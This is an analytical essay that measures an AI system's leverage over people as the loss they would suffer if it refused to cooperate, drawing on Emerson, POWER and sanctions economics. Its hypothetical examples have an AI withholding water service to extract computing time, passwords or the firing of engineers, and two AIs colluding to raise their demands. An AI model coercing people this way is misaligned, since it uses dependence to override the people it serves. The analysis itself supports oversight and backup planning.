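# Measuring an AI's leverage by what people lose if it stops cooperating

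## Emerson's account of power as dependence

The American sociologist Richard Emerson first stated power-dependence theory in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). The theory holds that one party has power over another to the extent that the other depends on it. An employer, for example, has much more power over a worker who could not easily find another job than over one who could start in a similar post next week. The theory was meant for people and groups, but it also suggests a way to think about artificial intelligence. People who hand over work to an AI system may come to rely on it. How much worse off they would be if it stopped cooperating gives some indication of its leverage, meaning the concessions it could obtain because people would lose by its refusal. Refusal here means only that the AI stops doing what it did for people, and excludes active harm such as sabotaging equipment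 or attacking someone.

This worry appears in writing on AI risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps legal authority over a system and physical access to the machines, but still finds the system hard to switch off because it has no workable alternative. Independent fallback systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and rehearsed procedures for changing over would make an interruption less disruptive. This account is plausible, but it does not show how dependent a given organisation is. Measuring that requires a definition of dependence and a way to calculate how well people could do without the AI.

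### Power as a property of a relation

Emerson argued that it is meaningless to call someone powerful without saying over whom. The same person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another, and such relations often don't fit into a single ranking. He therefore thought sociologists of his day were mistaken to rank a community's residents by power and call the ranking a power structure. Similarly, an AI system might have a great deal of power over a hospital that has let its specialists go and hardly any over a household that uses it for recipes.

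On Emerson's definition, A depends on B when A has goals that B's actions help A to reach. A's dependence rises with A's "motivational investment" in those goals, meaning how much A has at stake in them, and falls with how readily A can reach them outside the relation. Emerson used "goal" broadly enough to cover benefits a party receives without noticing them. He also insisted that the costs of the alternatives count. For example, other jobs reduce a worker's dependence on the present employer only to the extent that the worker can take them up at low cost.

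That last requirement matters a good deal for AI, because a substitute may exist but be hard to adopt. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) applies the theory to people who let an AI keep track of their commitments, preferences and past dealings. If users cannot take this record with them, they lose the accumulated history as well as the service when they change providers. They may also come to believe that they could not manage without the AI, which makes them less likely to try.

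Power, in turn, is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome. It is a potential. It shows itself only when A makes a demand that B would rather not meet, and it may exist for years without doing so. Nor does it stay within the area where the dependence arose. Someone who depends on a friend for affection may follow that friend into crime. The theory then joins the two ideas in a pair of equations:

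$$P_{ab} = D_{ba}, \qquad P_{ba} = D_{ab}$$

Here $P_{ab}$ is the power of A over B and $D_{ba}$ is the dependence of B on A. Both equations hold at once, so the difference $P_{ab} - P_{ba}$ gives A's power advantage. If two parties need each other badly and equally, their power is balanced and the advantage is zero, but each can still strongly influence the other.

One of Emerson's examples shows how much power depends on alternatives. Two children, A and B, have only each other to play with. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not with B. B is no weaker than before and wants to play just as much, but A now needs B less. Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate their games.

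Such an imbalance can shrink in four ways, which Emerson called balancing operations. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger one supplies, or find it elsewhere. The stronger party can come to care more about what the weaker one supplies, typically recognition and status, or it can lose its alternatives to the weaker party, as an employer does when its workers form a union. The fallback systems that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends are an example of the weaker party finding another source.

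### What Emerson left open

Emerson's theory does not give a formula for calculating dependence. He wrote that dependence is "directly proportional" to the stake and "inversely proportional" to availability, which suggests dividing one by the other. In the same passage, however, he called the exact form of the joint function an empirical question and claimed to give only the direction of each effect. The quotient would also be a poor measure, because it makes dependence infinite whenever no alternative exists, even if the stake is trivial.

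He also declined to say how a researcher should measure either quantity, because the concepts had to apply to playmates, lenders and nations alike, and no single operational definition (a rule that turns a concept into something observable) would suit them all. Several such definitions might serve the same concept without agreeing with each other, even in the same study. He did say that an operational definition of power must refer to changes in B's conduct that A's demands cause.

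The only figures in Emerson's article are made up for illustration. He imagined a group of five and gave each member a score from 1 to 5 for how much the group depends on that member, and another for how much the member depends on the group. The most valued member scores 5 and 1, so the group is at a disadvantage of 4 in dealing with that person. Subtracting one score from the other makes sense only if both are on the same scale, and he offered no way to construct one. As evidence, he mentioned two experiments in which conformity to a group rose with members' investment in the group and fell with their acceptance in other groups. These results support the directions of the effects he proposed but don't establish their size.

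A further difficulty is that the equation $P_{ab} = D_{ba}$ is a premise. It equates the resistance A could overcome with B's need. An exact figure for how much people would lose if an AI refused to cooperate would therefore measure their dependence, but it would measure the AI's power only if people give way roughly in proportion to what they stand to lose. The theory assumes that they do without showing it.

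Applying the theory to an AI raises the question of who holds the power. The definition of dependence still applies, since it requires only that B's actions help A reach a goal, even if B wants nothing. But power is exercised through demands, and someone has to make them. If a company decides when its system stops serving customers, the customers' dependence gives the company power. Their dependence gives the AI power to the extent that the AI itself can decide to stop.

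### States, policies and games

We need a more exact language for stake and availability before we can compute anything, and the theory of sequential decisions provides it. To introduce the terms, suppose a small clinic uses an AI to read its X-rays, and there is also a radiologist in the next town.

A *state* is a description of how things stand at a given moment, complete enough to determine what can happen next. In one state, for example, the AI is reading X-rays and the radiologist is taking new clients. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Two examples are "use the AI while it works, and hire the radiologist if it stops" and "use the AI while it works, and otherwise go without". Suppose a day of the AI's readings is worth 10 to the clinic, a day of the radiologist's is worth 7 because they are slower and cost more, and a day without readings is worth 1. Suppose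 also that each day counts for nine-tenths as much as the day before it. Getting 10 every day is then worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, for a total of 100.

A party's *attainable utility* in a given state is the highest expected value it can reach from there through its choice of actions. While the AI cooperates, the clinic's attainable utility is 100. If the AI permanently refuses to cooperate, the clinic can go without readings and get 10, or hire the radiologist and get 65 (70 minus a one-off 5 for setting up the arrangement). Its attainable utility is then 65, the value of the better option, even if the clinic might choose the worse one. The refusal therefore lowers the clinic's attainable utility by 35, which is its withdrawal loss. If the radiologist had already retired, the loss would be 90.

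So far we have taken the AI's conduct as given. In a *Markov game*, or stochastic game, several parties act repeatedly, and their joint actions determine what each receives and what state comes next, possibly with an element of chance. Lloyd Shapley introduced these models in the early 1950s. In the clinic's game, the AI chooses each day between reading and refusing, while the clinic chooses between the AI, the radiologist and doing without.

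When there are several players, what the clinic can attain depends on what the AI will do. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, illustrates this with a team project. How good a result one member can hope for depends on whether the teammates carry out every request, actively work against it, or pursue their own aims. Refusal is more like a fourth case, in which the teammates stay home. The member must then do the project alone, which is worse than having willing teammates but better than having teammates who sabotage the work.

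### POWER and why it can miss dependence

AI researchers already have a well-known formal measure of power, built from attainable utility, that might seem sufficient here. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to study whether AI agents with many different goals would tend to seek power. They write it as POWER to distinguish it from the everyday word. Their setting is a Markov decision process, which is a Markov game with a single player.

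The idea is that an agent is powerful in a state if it could do well from there whatever it happened to want. A goal takes the form of a reward function $R$, which gives every state a number. For each goal one finds the agent's attainable utility from state $s$, which Turner and colleagues call the optimal value and write $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount rate (nine-tenths in the clinic's case). One then averages over a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of possible goals:

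$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\big]$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The fraction in front keeps the result finite when the distant future counts almost as much as the present.

In a small example from the paper, every state has an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down can only stay where it is, so its POWER is the average of one draw, ½. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers has a POWER of ⅔, the average of the larger of two draws. More options mean more POWER, and Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the futures open from one state include a copy of those open from another, up to a renaming of states, the first state has at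 least as much POWER for most distributions of goals.

The word "most" is needed because POWER depends on the probability distribution over goals. If all the probability goes to a goal of being shut down, then shutdown is the state with the greatest POWER. Tarsney (2025) finds a related limit in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, using decision trees instead of Markov decision processes. One often cannot rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about what the agent wants.

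POWER measures something different from what Emerson was describing, which is not a fault in it. Philosophers separate *power-to*, the capacity to do things, from *power-over*, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that definitions of power in the AI safety literature mostly concern power-to, and that one party can gain power-to while nobody else loses any. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and the patients gain as well. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar objection to the formal results. An agent that seeks POWER is trying to be well placed to reach its goals, and the theorems are consistent with its goal being to save the whales.

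The clinic example shows that people can become more dependent on an AI without any change in its POWER. Each day the AI can read the X-rays or refuse, and it can keep doing either indefinitely. At first, a radiologist takes over when it refuses. The AI therefore has two situations to choose between, and with uniform random goals its POWER is ⅔. Then the radiologist retires, so nobody reads the X-rays if the AI refuses. The clinic's loss from a refusal rises from 35 to 90, but the AI still has two situations to choose between and its POWER is still ⅔. This tie doesn't depend on the uniform distribution, because the AI's options before and after the retirement are the same except for the names of the situations.

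The measure can also change when dependence does not. Thorstad imagines adding to an AI's environment a large, fully connected network of states called Dreamland, which the AI can enter but never leave, and where it does nothing more important than counting sheep. He uses the case to question what the theorems imply about shutdown. It is also an example of an AI that has many options, and therefore high POWER, but that no one needs to depend on.

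People's dependence can raise the AI's POWER if it leads them to concede more. For example, the clinic, with no radiologist to turn to, might now agree to give the AI extra computing time if it demanded some. That would put a third situation within the AI's reach, and its POWER would rise, since the largest of three random draws averages ¾. But to add this situation to the model, one must already know that the clinic would give in, and the measure was supposed to help find out how much people would concede.

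A more promising repair is to evaluate the clinic's position instead of the AI's. Stavrianos grants that the single-agent formula cannot account for what other agents do, and extends it to games by holding the other players' strategies fixed and asking how well one player could do in response, on average over that player's goals. That player can be the clinic, with the AI's strategy fixed at refusal. The radiologist's retirement then shows up as a fall in what the clinic can attain. Averaging over every goal the clinic might conceivably have would still be odd, because dependence in Emerson's sense concerns the goals in which a party actually has a stake, such as the clinic's goal of getting its X-rays read.

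## Defining leverage as the loss from refusal

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which studies an AI that influences a person only through advice, also rejects averaging over every conceivable goal. Its measures of power use no probability distribution over goals, because the person has only one set of preferences. Once the goals are fixed, dependence can be defined by comparing what happens if the AI cooperates with what happens if it refuses.

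The withdrawal loss in state $s$ is

$$L(s) = V_{\text{coop}}(s) - V_{\text{refuse}}(s)$$

Here $V_{\text{coop}}(s)$ is people's attainable utility if the AI goes on cooperating, and $V_{\text{refuse}}(s)$ is their attainable utility from the same state if it refuses. Written out in full, with $\pi$ for people's policy and $U$ for the total value they receive, the two terms are

$$V_{\text{coop}}(s) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\,[\,U \mid s, \pi, \text{AI cooperates}\,], \qquad V_{\text{refuse}}(s) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\,[\,U \mid s, \pi, \text{AI refuses}\,]$$

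Each term has its own maximum, so people can follow one policy while the AI works and another after it stops. Refusal excludes active harm, whereas De Luca's index of power in *Mapping Power Relations* (2025) compares one player acting for another with the same player acting against the other.

Suppose an AI runs a town's water system, setting the pumps, valves and chemical doses. The service is worth 100 a year to the residents. If the AI refused, the town's engineers could run the plant by hand, but the supply would be less reliable and worth only 60, so the withdrawal loss is 40. Now the town installs a backup control system. It would provide water worth 90, and switching to it would cost 5, so it yields 85 and the loss falls to 15. As in the clinic's case, the AI's own options have not changed. The backup's purchase price doesn't count towards the loss, because the town has already paid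 it whether or not the AI refuses.

If people can ignore the AI without penalty, the loss cannot be negative, because every option they have after a refusal is also open to them while it cooperates. A negative loss would mean that the AI's "cooperation" was making them worse off and that they could not decline it.

### Why the old policy cannot stay fixed

The loss from refusal should be calculated on the assumption that people can change what they do once the AI stops cooperating. The residents currently leave the controls alone. If they still left them alone after a refusal, the taps would run dry and the loss would be 100. It would still be 100 after the town installed the backup, because nobody would switch it on. Assuming that people carry on as before therefore removes alternatives from the measure, and alternatives are half of Emerson's definition of dependence.

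The shortcut of holding the old policy fixed also fails to give a unique answer, because the part of a policy that covers refusal makes no difference while the AI cooperates. Residents who leave the controls to the AI earn 100 a year whether they plan to wait if it stops or to send in the engineers. Both policies are optimal under cooperation, but the loss is 100 if the residents wait and 40 if they send in the engineers. No fixed policy can do better after a refusal than the best policy for that situation, so holding an optimal old policy fixed can overstate the withdrawal loss but never understate it.

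The closest published counterpart to $L$ comes from the economics of sanctions. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024) models a dominant country that threatens to stop supplying foreign firms unless they meet its demands. A firm that complies chooses the most profitable mix of all the inputs on the market, while a firm that declines must choose from the inputs the dominant country doesn't control. The country's power depends on the difference between the firm's profits in the two cases. Replacing the country with an AI and profit with attainable utility gives $L$.

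People can choose their best policy only from those they are able to carry out, so the state $s$ should record whether the engineers still know how to run the plant by hand and whether the spare parts are in stock. If the engineers have forgotten how, running the plant by hand is worth less than 60, and the loss is correspondingly larger.

### Stake and availability as a difference

Emerson's two variables reappear if we consider a goal that people either reach or miss. Let $S$ be the stake, meaning how much better it is to reach the goal than to miss it. Let $p$ be the chance of reaching it with the AI and $q$ the chance by the best alternative. The value of missing the goal appears in both worlds and cancels out, which leaves

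$$L = S\,(p - q)$$

If switching to an alternative has a cost, $k$, the loss is $S(p-q)+k$. In the town, $S$ is 100 a year and $p$ is 1, because the AI always delivers. With manual operation, $q$ is 0.6, so the loss is 40. With the backup, $q$ is 0.9 and $k$ is 5, so the loss is 10 + 5 = 15. The best alternative has the highest value of $Sq - k$, so it may not be the most reliable one if that one is expensive to adopt.

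Emerson did not propose this formula, but it moves in the directions he specified. It also makes explicit how well the AI performs, which his two variables leave implicit. An AI can gain leverage just by becoming better at its job. If a better AI raised the value of the water service to 110 and running it manually still yielded 60, the loss would grow from 40 to 50. Clayton and colleagues likewise find that a dominant country can gain power either by making its supplies more attractive or by making life without them worse.

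The difference can never exceed the stake plus any switching cost, whereas the quotient of stake and availability becomes infinite when no alternative exists. The quotient can also rank services in the wrong order. For the town's water, with manual running as the alternative, the quotient is 100/0.6, or about 167. Suppose the AI also runs an ornamental fountain worth 1 a year, and the engineers could keep it going only one day in 200. The quotient for the fountain is 1/0.005, or 200, so the residents would appear to depend on the AI more for the fountain than for their water, even though the withdrawal loss from the fountain is just under 1.

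A difference can still grow without limit if the scale of value does. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, derive the loss to a small country that a dominant one cuts off from some of its imports:

$$V_{\text{access}} - V_{\text{cut off}} = \frac{\beta}{\sigma - 1}\,\log\frac{1}{1-\Omega}$$

$\Omega$ is the share of the country's spending that goes on the threatened goods, $\sigma$, which here must exceed 1, measures how easily other goods can replace them, and $\beta$ describes returns to scale in production. If the fraction in front equals 1, the loss is about 1.9 when the threatened goods make up 85 percent of spending, 3.0 at 95 percent and 4.6 at 99 percent. The loss has no upper limit as the share approaches 100 percent, because the formula measures value by the logarithm of consumption, which falls without limit as consumption approaches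 zero. Measured in consumption itself, the loss cannot exceed the country's total consumption.

In their 2024 paper, Clayton and colleagues call the difference between controlling 95 and 85 percent of an input "enormous", because the extra 10 percent gives a medium-sized economy a workable alternative. The formula $S(p-q)$ does not reproduce this, since it gives every percentage point of availability the same weight. Equal weights are implausible for water because the litres people drink matter far more than the litres they put on the lawn, so a small emergency supply could remove much of the loss. The general definition of $L$ can allow for this by giving the first litres a higher value in $V_{\text{refuse}}$.

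### The largest demand people will accept

Suppose now that the AI will refuse to run the water system unless the residents grant it something, such as extra computing time, that costs them $c$ a year. If they accept, they have $V_{\text{coop}} - c$. If they decline, they have $V_{\text{refuse}}$. Accepting leaves them no worse off than declining only if

$$V_{\text{coop}} - c \;\ge\; V_{\text{refuse}}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c \;\le\; V_{\text{coop}} - V_{\text{refuse}} = L$$

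The largest demand the residents will meet is therefore $L$. To keep the AI working, they would give up at most 40 a year without the backup and at most 15 with it. At those limits, they are indifferent between meeting the demand and refusing it.

Economists call this condition a participation constraint. Clayton and colleagues describe the slack in it as the most the dominant country can ask, since the target would refuse anything more. They also prove, in the 2024 paper, that the dominant country's best offer uses up all the slack and leaves the target with what it would have had without access. In the town, residents who face the largest acceptable demand therefore end up with 60 if they have no backup and 85 if they have one, so the backup is worth 25 a year to them even if it never runs.

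Russia is a real example of preparing alternatives in advance. After the sanctions of 2014, it reduced its financial dependence on the United States and its allies. Clayton and colleagues estimate that this had roughly halved those countries' financial power over Russia by 2021. They base the estimate on applying their model to spending data, not on observing what Russia conceded.

The derivation can also explain Emerson's equation $P_{ab} = D_{ba}$, which he stated as a premise. Emerson treated resistance to a demand as the cost of meeting it. If A's power is the most resistance A could overcome in B, it is the largest $c$ that B would accept. If B's dependence is B's loss from A's withdrawal, the two are equal because people choose the better of their options. In the same year, John Harsanyi made a similar argument in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person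 bargaining* (1962), that what B loses by not complying measures the strength of A's power over B.

$L$ limits how much people would lose by making a concession, which can differ greatly from what the concession is worth to the AI. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses "Micro-Power" for the highest private cost of the actions a dominant country can demand, and "Macro-Power" for the value of those actions to the country itself. Suppose the AI wants the passwords to the town's other computer systems, and the residents think they would lose 2 by handing them over. A withdrawal loss of 15 is more than enough to obtain the passwords, however useful they are to the AI. A small withdrawal loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the AI can obtain only unimportant things.

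The demands people will accept to avoid a given loss can also change over time. Emerson described "cost reduction", in which people change their values so that a demand hurts less. If the residents would at first pay 50 a year to avoid having the AI monitor their homes, they will decline the monitoring, because they would lose only 40 from the AI's refusal. If they later mind the monitoring less and would pay only 30 to avoid it, they will accept, even though their dependence on the AI has not changed.

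One precaution is to measure $V_{\text{coop}}$ before subtracting any concession. Wiese (2012), in *The Shapley-Emerson framework and the power-definition paradox*, shows what can happen otherwise. He interprets Emerson's dependence as the payoff one party would lose if the other withdrew, and applies this to a market in which one person owns a left glove and four people each own a right glove. A pair is worth 1, and a single glove is worth nothing. He predicts the payoffs with the Shapley value, which gives each player an average of what that player adds to the possible groups of players. The owner of the left glove gets 4/5, and each of the others gets 1/20.

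If a buyer withdraws, the payoff to the owner of the only left glove falls from 4/5 to 3/4, a loss of 1/20. If the owner withdraws, the buyer also loses 1/20, although one would expect the owner to depend far less on any one buyer than the buyer does on the owner. The buyer has little to lose because the price of the left glove is already high. Similarly, residents who already concede 40 a year to the water AI are left with 60, the same as they would have if it refused. Measured after the concession, their loss from refusal is zero, so they look independent even though they have given up everything the AI could extract. The loss measured after concessions is useful for showing how much more the AI could demand.

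### What the result depends on

The derivation describes a single demand, so if accepting it makes people more dependent later, $c$ has to include that. Suppose the AI asks the town to dismiss its engineers. The residents might lose only 2 in the current year by agreeing, but they could no longer run the plant by hand, and without that backup the loss from a refusal would rise from 40 to 100. Clayton and colleagues show that a dominant country has a reason to make such demands. It may require its partners to use fewer domestic alternatives so that its threats are more effective.

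The demand must also be a final offer that people believe. If the residents could haggle, they might keep part of the 40. If they thought the AI would carry out its threat with probability $t$, declining would be worth $V_{\text{coop}} - tL$ to them, and the largest demand they would accept would be $tL$, which is 20 when $t$ is one half. Clayton and colleagues scale down the gap in the same way, with a multiplier that can represent either the target's bargaining position or its chance of evading the punishment. Whether a threat is believable depends partly on how much carrying it out would hurt whoever made it. Clayton and colleagues note that a country that threatens to stop selling might back down because it would have to find other buyers, unless it has a reputation to protect with other targets. The residents must also trust the AI to keep working once they have met the demand.

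Both sides must know what each world is worth, as Clayton and colleagues also assume in their model. If the residents wrongly thought that manual running would yield only 30, they would accept a demand of up to 70. If only the AI made this mistake, it might demand 70 and be refused. The residents would then be left with 60 and the AI with nothing, although a smaller demand could have left both better off.

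Finally, the loss from meeting the AI's demand and the loss from its refusal must be in a common unit. We cannot subtract computing time from clean water, for example, until we value both on one scale. If the residents cannot say how much water they would give up to avoid a political concession, we cannot use the inequality to predict whether they will make that concession.

### Perfect substitutes, worthless services and mutual backups

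A definition of dependence should give sensible answers in extreme cases. Suppose the town has a second control system that performs as well as the AI and can take over without any loss. $V_{\text{refuse}}$ is then 100 and the withdrawal loss is zero, although the residents need water as much as ever. The quotient of stake and availability would still be 100. The zero withdrawal loss agrees with the literature on sanctions. According to a column published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, a threat is worthless if the target can easily find a substitute for what it would lose.

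Now suppose the AI also writes a daily poem about the reservoir, which nobody else could write but nobody reads. People have no stake in the poem, so the loss is again zero. In both cases the AI's cooperation makes no difference to what people can attain. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* similarly requires an adviser's power to be exactly zero if the advice has no causal effect.

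Two AIs that back each other up are a harder case. Suppose A runs the water system in the north of the town and B runs it in the south, and each can take over the other's half with a slight drop in quality. If both refuse, the engineers run everything by hand.

| Who refuses | Residents can attain | Withdrawal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 0 |
| A only | 95 | 5 |
| B only | 95 | 5 |
| Both | 60 | 40 |

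Taken separately, neither AI seems to have much leverage. Even if both made demands at the same time, neither could get more than 5, because the residents could meet one AI's demand and have it replace the other. The residents would concede at most 10 in total. If A and B acted together, the residents could no longer use one to replace the other, and the limit would rise to 40.

According to the same RIETI column, a country's threat to withdraw two inputs at once generally inflicts greater losses than threats to withdraw them separately. Clayton and colleagues prove that a dominant country can do no better than to threaten to withhold every input it controls, directly or through firms that depend on it. In their 2026 paper, power also comes from joint threats, but mostly by a different mechanism. The prospect of losing all its suppliers at once deters a firm from cheating any of them, so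 suppliers can trust it with larger orders. The firm gains from this, and the dominant country can demand part of the gain.

Adding separate losses can also overstate the loss from a joint refusal. Suppose A pumps all the town's water and B treats it, and the engineers would have to run the whole plant by hand if either one stopped. Each AI's refusal then causes a loss of 40, and so does a refusal by both, although the separate losses sum to 80. One should therefore calculate $L$ for every group of systems that might refuse together, such as several copies of one model or all the systems under one company's control.

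## Earlier formal measures of dependence and influence

Multi-agent systems are groups of programs, robots or people that pursue goals in a shared environment. Researchers who study them have had to describe dependence among many more parties than the few in the town's water system. These researchers and later writers on game theory and AI safety have produced several formal measures that resemble withdrawal loss, but each also measures something that a measure based on refusal leaves out.

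### Needing an agent and doing better with it

The multi-agent tradition goes back to work by Cristiano Castelfranchi and colleagues in 1992. On their definition, one agent depends on another for an act if the act would help it reach a goal, it cannot reach the goal itself, and the other agent can. Jaime Sichman and Rosaria Conte represented these relations as networks. *Contextual and Possibilistic Reasoning for Coalition Formation* (Bikakis and Caire, 2020) describes the networks as diagrams in which arrows labelled with goals link agents to the actions they need. This literature defines power as the ability to fulfil a goal, which is a form of power-to.

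*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) distinguishes strong dependence, in which A needs B, from weak dependence, in which A is merely better off relying on B. In the formula $L = S(p-q)$, strong dependence corresponds to $q = 0$ and weak dependence to any $q$ between 0 and $p$. The clinic depends weakly on its AI while the radiologist is available and strongly after the radiologist retires. Weak dependence covers both a radiologist who is nearly as good as the AI and one who is barely better than nothing, but the withdrawal loss is smaller in the first case.

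Dependence networks contain information that a single loss figure leaves out, namely which goals are at stake and who else has to act before the clinic gets its readings. Bikakis and Caire use these networks to work out which groups of agents could reach their goals together. They attach a degree of certainty to each relation because agents sometimes fail at their tasks.

Huang and colleagues also treat dependence as something that A *believes* about B, since beliefs guide the decision to rely on someone. They attribute a fatal crash of a Tesla on autopilot to the driver's over-reliance. A driver who could have steered well may still leave the steering to the car. Withdrawal loss would then be small, because it depends on what people could do without the system, not on how much they use it.

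### Dependence in a two-player game

Grossi and Turrini's *Dependence Theory via Game Theory* (2010) gave the idea a precise meaning in games, which they developed further in an article of 2012. Player $i$ depends on player $j$ in a given outcome if $j$'s move is the best one *for* $i$, given what everyone else is doing. Their main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with Row's payoff first in each cell:

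| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players defect, each does what is best for itself and neither depends on the other. If Row defects and Column cooperates, Row depends on Column, because Column's cooperation gives Row 3 instead of 1. Column cooperates at its own expense, since it would get 1 instead of 0 by defecting. If both cooperate, each depends on the other.

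Grossi and Turrini define dependence relative to an outcome, so Row depends on Column in some cells and not in others. The withdrawal loss is the same in every cell. If we treat defection as refusal, Row can get at most 3 when Column cooperates and at most 1 when Column refuses, so the loss is 2. Grossi and Turrini also use only each player's ranking of the outcomes, so multiplying every payoff by a thousand would leave their dependence relations unchanged but raise the withdrawal loss to 2,000.

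Their definition is more seriously limited as a measure of leverage because it holds $i$'s own move fixed. Suppose the residents leave the water controls alone while the AI runs the plant. Given the residents' move, running the plant is the best thing the AI can do for them, so they depend on the AI. They would still count as depending on the AI if they had a perfect backup, because switching to the backup would change their move. The definition also counts ties as dependence. If nobody cares whether the AI writes its poem about the reservoir, writing it and not writing it are both "best" for the residents, so they depend on the AI either way.

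These features matter less for Grossi and Turrini's own purpose, which was to find out when players can usefully exchange favours. They look for cycles of dependence, in which each player's move benefits the next and the last player's move benefits the first. In their jury example, three jurors all want a guilty verdict, but each would rather let the other two vote for it. If all three vote guilty, each gets a payoff of 3. A juror who switched to innocent would get 4 and reduce the others to 2, so every guilty vote is a favour to the other jurors.

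In *Dependence in Games and Dependence Games*, Grossi and Turrini prove that an outcome consists of such cycles exactly when it would be stable if the players exchanged moves in a suitable way. They illustrate the exchange with a puzzle about two horsemen racing for a prize that goes to the owner of the *slower* horse. Neither wants to move until a passer-by suggests that they swap horses, which gives each a reason to ride as fast as possible.

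When dependence runs in a cycle, power can be balanced in a way that withdrawal losses between pairs don't show. Suppose A needs B, B needs C, and C needs A. Each pair looks one-sided on its own. B, for example, seems to have power over A, while A has none over B. But the three could agree that each will help the party that needs it.

### The range between help and harm

De Luca's index of power puts a number on how much one player can affect another. Let $E_j$ be the payoff that $j$ can expect. The power of $i$ over $j$ is

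$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{E_j(i \text{ acts for } j) - E_j(i \text{ acts against } j)}{E_j(\text{all act for } j) - E_j(\text{all act against } j)}$$

In the numerator, $i$ adopts $j$'s interests as its only goal and then adopts the opposite goal, while all the other players pursue their own interests. In the denominator, every player, including $j$, adopts $j$'s interests and then the opposite goal. De Luca interprets the result as the share of the possible variation in $j$'s payoff that $i$ controls alone. A value of 1 means that $i$ alone decides how well $j$ does, and 0 means that $i$ makes no difference. The value is negative if $i$'s attempts to help leave $j$ worse off than its attempts to harm.

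In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, Row always does better by defecting, so it gets 3 if Column helps it and 1 if Column works against it. Row would get 3 if both players served its interests and 0 if both worked against them. Column's power over Row is therefore (3 − 1)/(3 − 0), or ⅔.

In this game, the most hostile thing Column can do is refuse to cooperate, but the AI in the water system could do worse than refuse. Suppose it could wreck the pumps, leaving the residents with only 10 a year, or 0 if they joined in. The index is then (100 − 10)/(100 − 0), or 0.9. Installing the backup control system reduces the withdrawal loss from 40 to 15, but the index stays at 0.9 because the backup controls the same pumps. To measure refusal on De Luca's scale, we could replace the hostile case in the numerator with refusal. The figure would then fall from 0.4 to 0.15 when the town installs the backup.

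The difference can be much larger. An AI that provides no service but could open the gates of a dam has no leverage from refusal, yet its index could be close to 1. Anyone worried about sabotage needs to measure the ability to do such damage separately.

The drawback of dividing by the full range is that it removes the size of the stake. An AI that alone decided whether the town's ornamental fountain ran would score 1 for the fountain, higher than the 0.9 for the water supply, even though residents would give up far more to keep their water. The index is still useful for comparing how fully different players control an outcome.

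### Replacing a player's preferences

A player can also have power because the outcome reflects what it wants. Görlach and Motz (2024), in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games*, measure this by replacing one player's preferences with another's and calculating how much the outcome changes. They evaluate the change using the player's original preferences and divide it by the change that would occur if the player were a dictator. With more than two players, they repeat the calculation with each other player's preferences and average the results.

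Suppose two players bargain over a point on a line, and each loses one unit of utility for every unit of distance between the outcome and its favourite point. Player 1 favours 1 and player 2 favours 2. If they fail to agree, the outcome is 2.5. Player 1 makes a single offer of 1.5, which player 2 likes exactly as much as 2.5 and accepts.

If player 1 had player 2's preferences, the result would move to 2, which is half a unit worse by player 1's original preferences. For a dictator, the same replacement would move the result from 1 to 2, a full unit. Player 1's power is therefore ½, and a similar calculation gives ½ for player 2. Player 2's withdrawal loss also happens to be half a unit, since a fully cooperative player 1 would let it have 2 and a refusal would leave it with 2.5. Player 1's offer leaves player 2 no better off than a refusal would.

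Görlach and Motz show that their measure of power is the only one that satisfies five conditions. Two of these are that a player whose preferences never affect the outcome has a power of 0 and that a dictator has a power of 1. The conditions are reasonable, but a player's power under them can differ from its success and from how much others depend on it. In one example, player 1 receives a whole cake with probability 0.9. Otherwise player 2 proposes a division, and if player 1 rejects it, neither gets anything. Player 2 proposes to keep everything, and player 1 accepts because it has nothing to gain by objecting. Player 1 can expect nine-tenths of the cake, and player 2 can't get any without player 1's consent. Player 1's power is still 0, because the outcome would be the same if it wanted player 2 to have the cake.

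When player 2 makes its proposal, it would lose the whole cake if player 1 refused. Player 2 depends completely on player 1, but player 1 gets nothing for agreeing because the rules let only player 2 make an offer at this stage. Withdrawal loss measures player 2's dependence, while Görlach and Motz's measure reflects player 1's inability to exploit it.

Applying the measure to an AI system requires knowing what the AI wants, which is an obvious difficulty. De Luca raises a different objection, that researchers have to choose which preferences are relevant. This is a weak objection to the final measure, which uses only the players' actual preferences and doesn't change if researchers add others to the list. But if an AI wanted exactly what the residents want, exchanging their preferences would change nothing, even if the AI were a dictator, and the measure would be zero divided by zero. Görlach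 and Motz exclude such cases by assuming a conflict of interest. With identical preferences, the residents' withdrawal loss would still be 40, and they would have the same reason to keep a backup in case the AI's aims changed.

*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) also varies an agent's own preferences while holding everyone else's fixed, and counts the outcomes the agent can obtain this way. In a vote between two options, an agent can obtain two outcomes if its vote is decisive and one if it is not. A water controller that ran the same program whatever happened, with only one possible outcome, would have no power by this measure, although the residents would lose 40 if it broke down.

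### Influence without dependence

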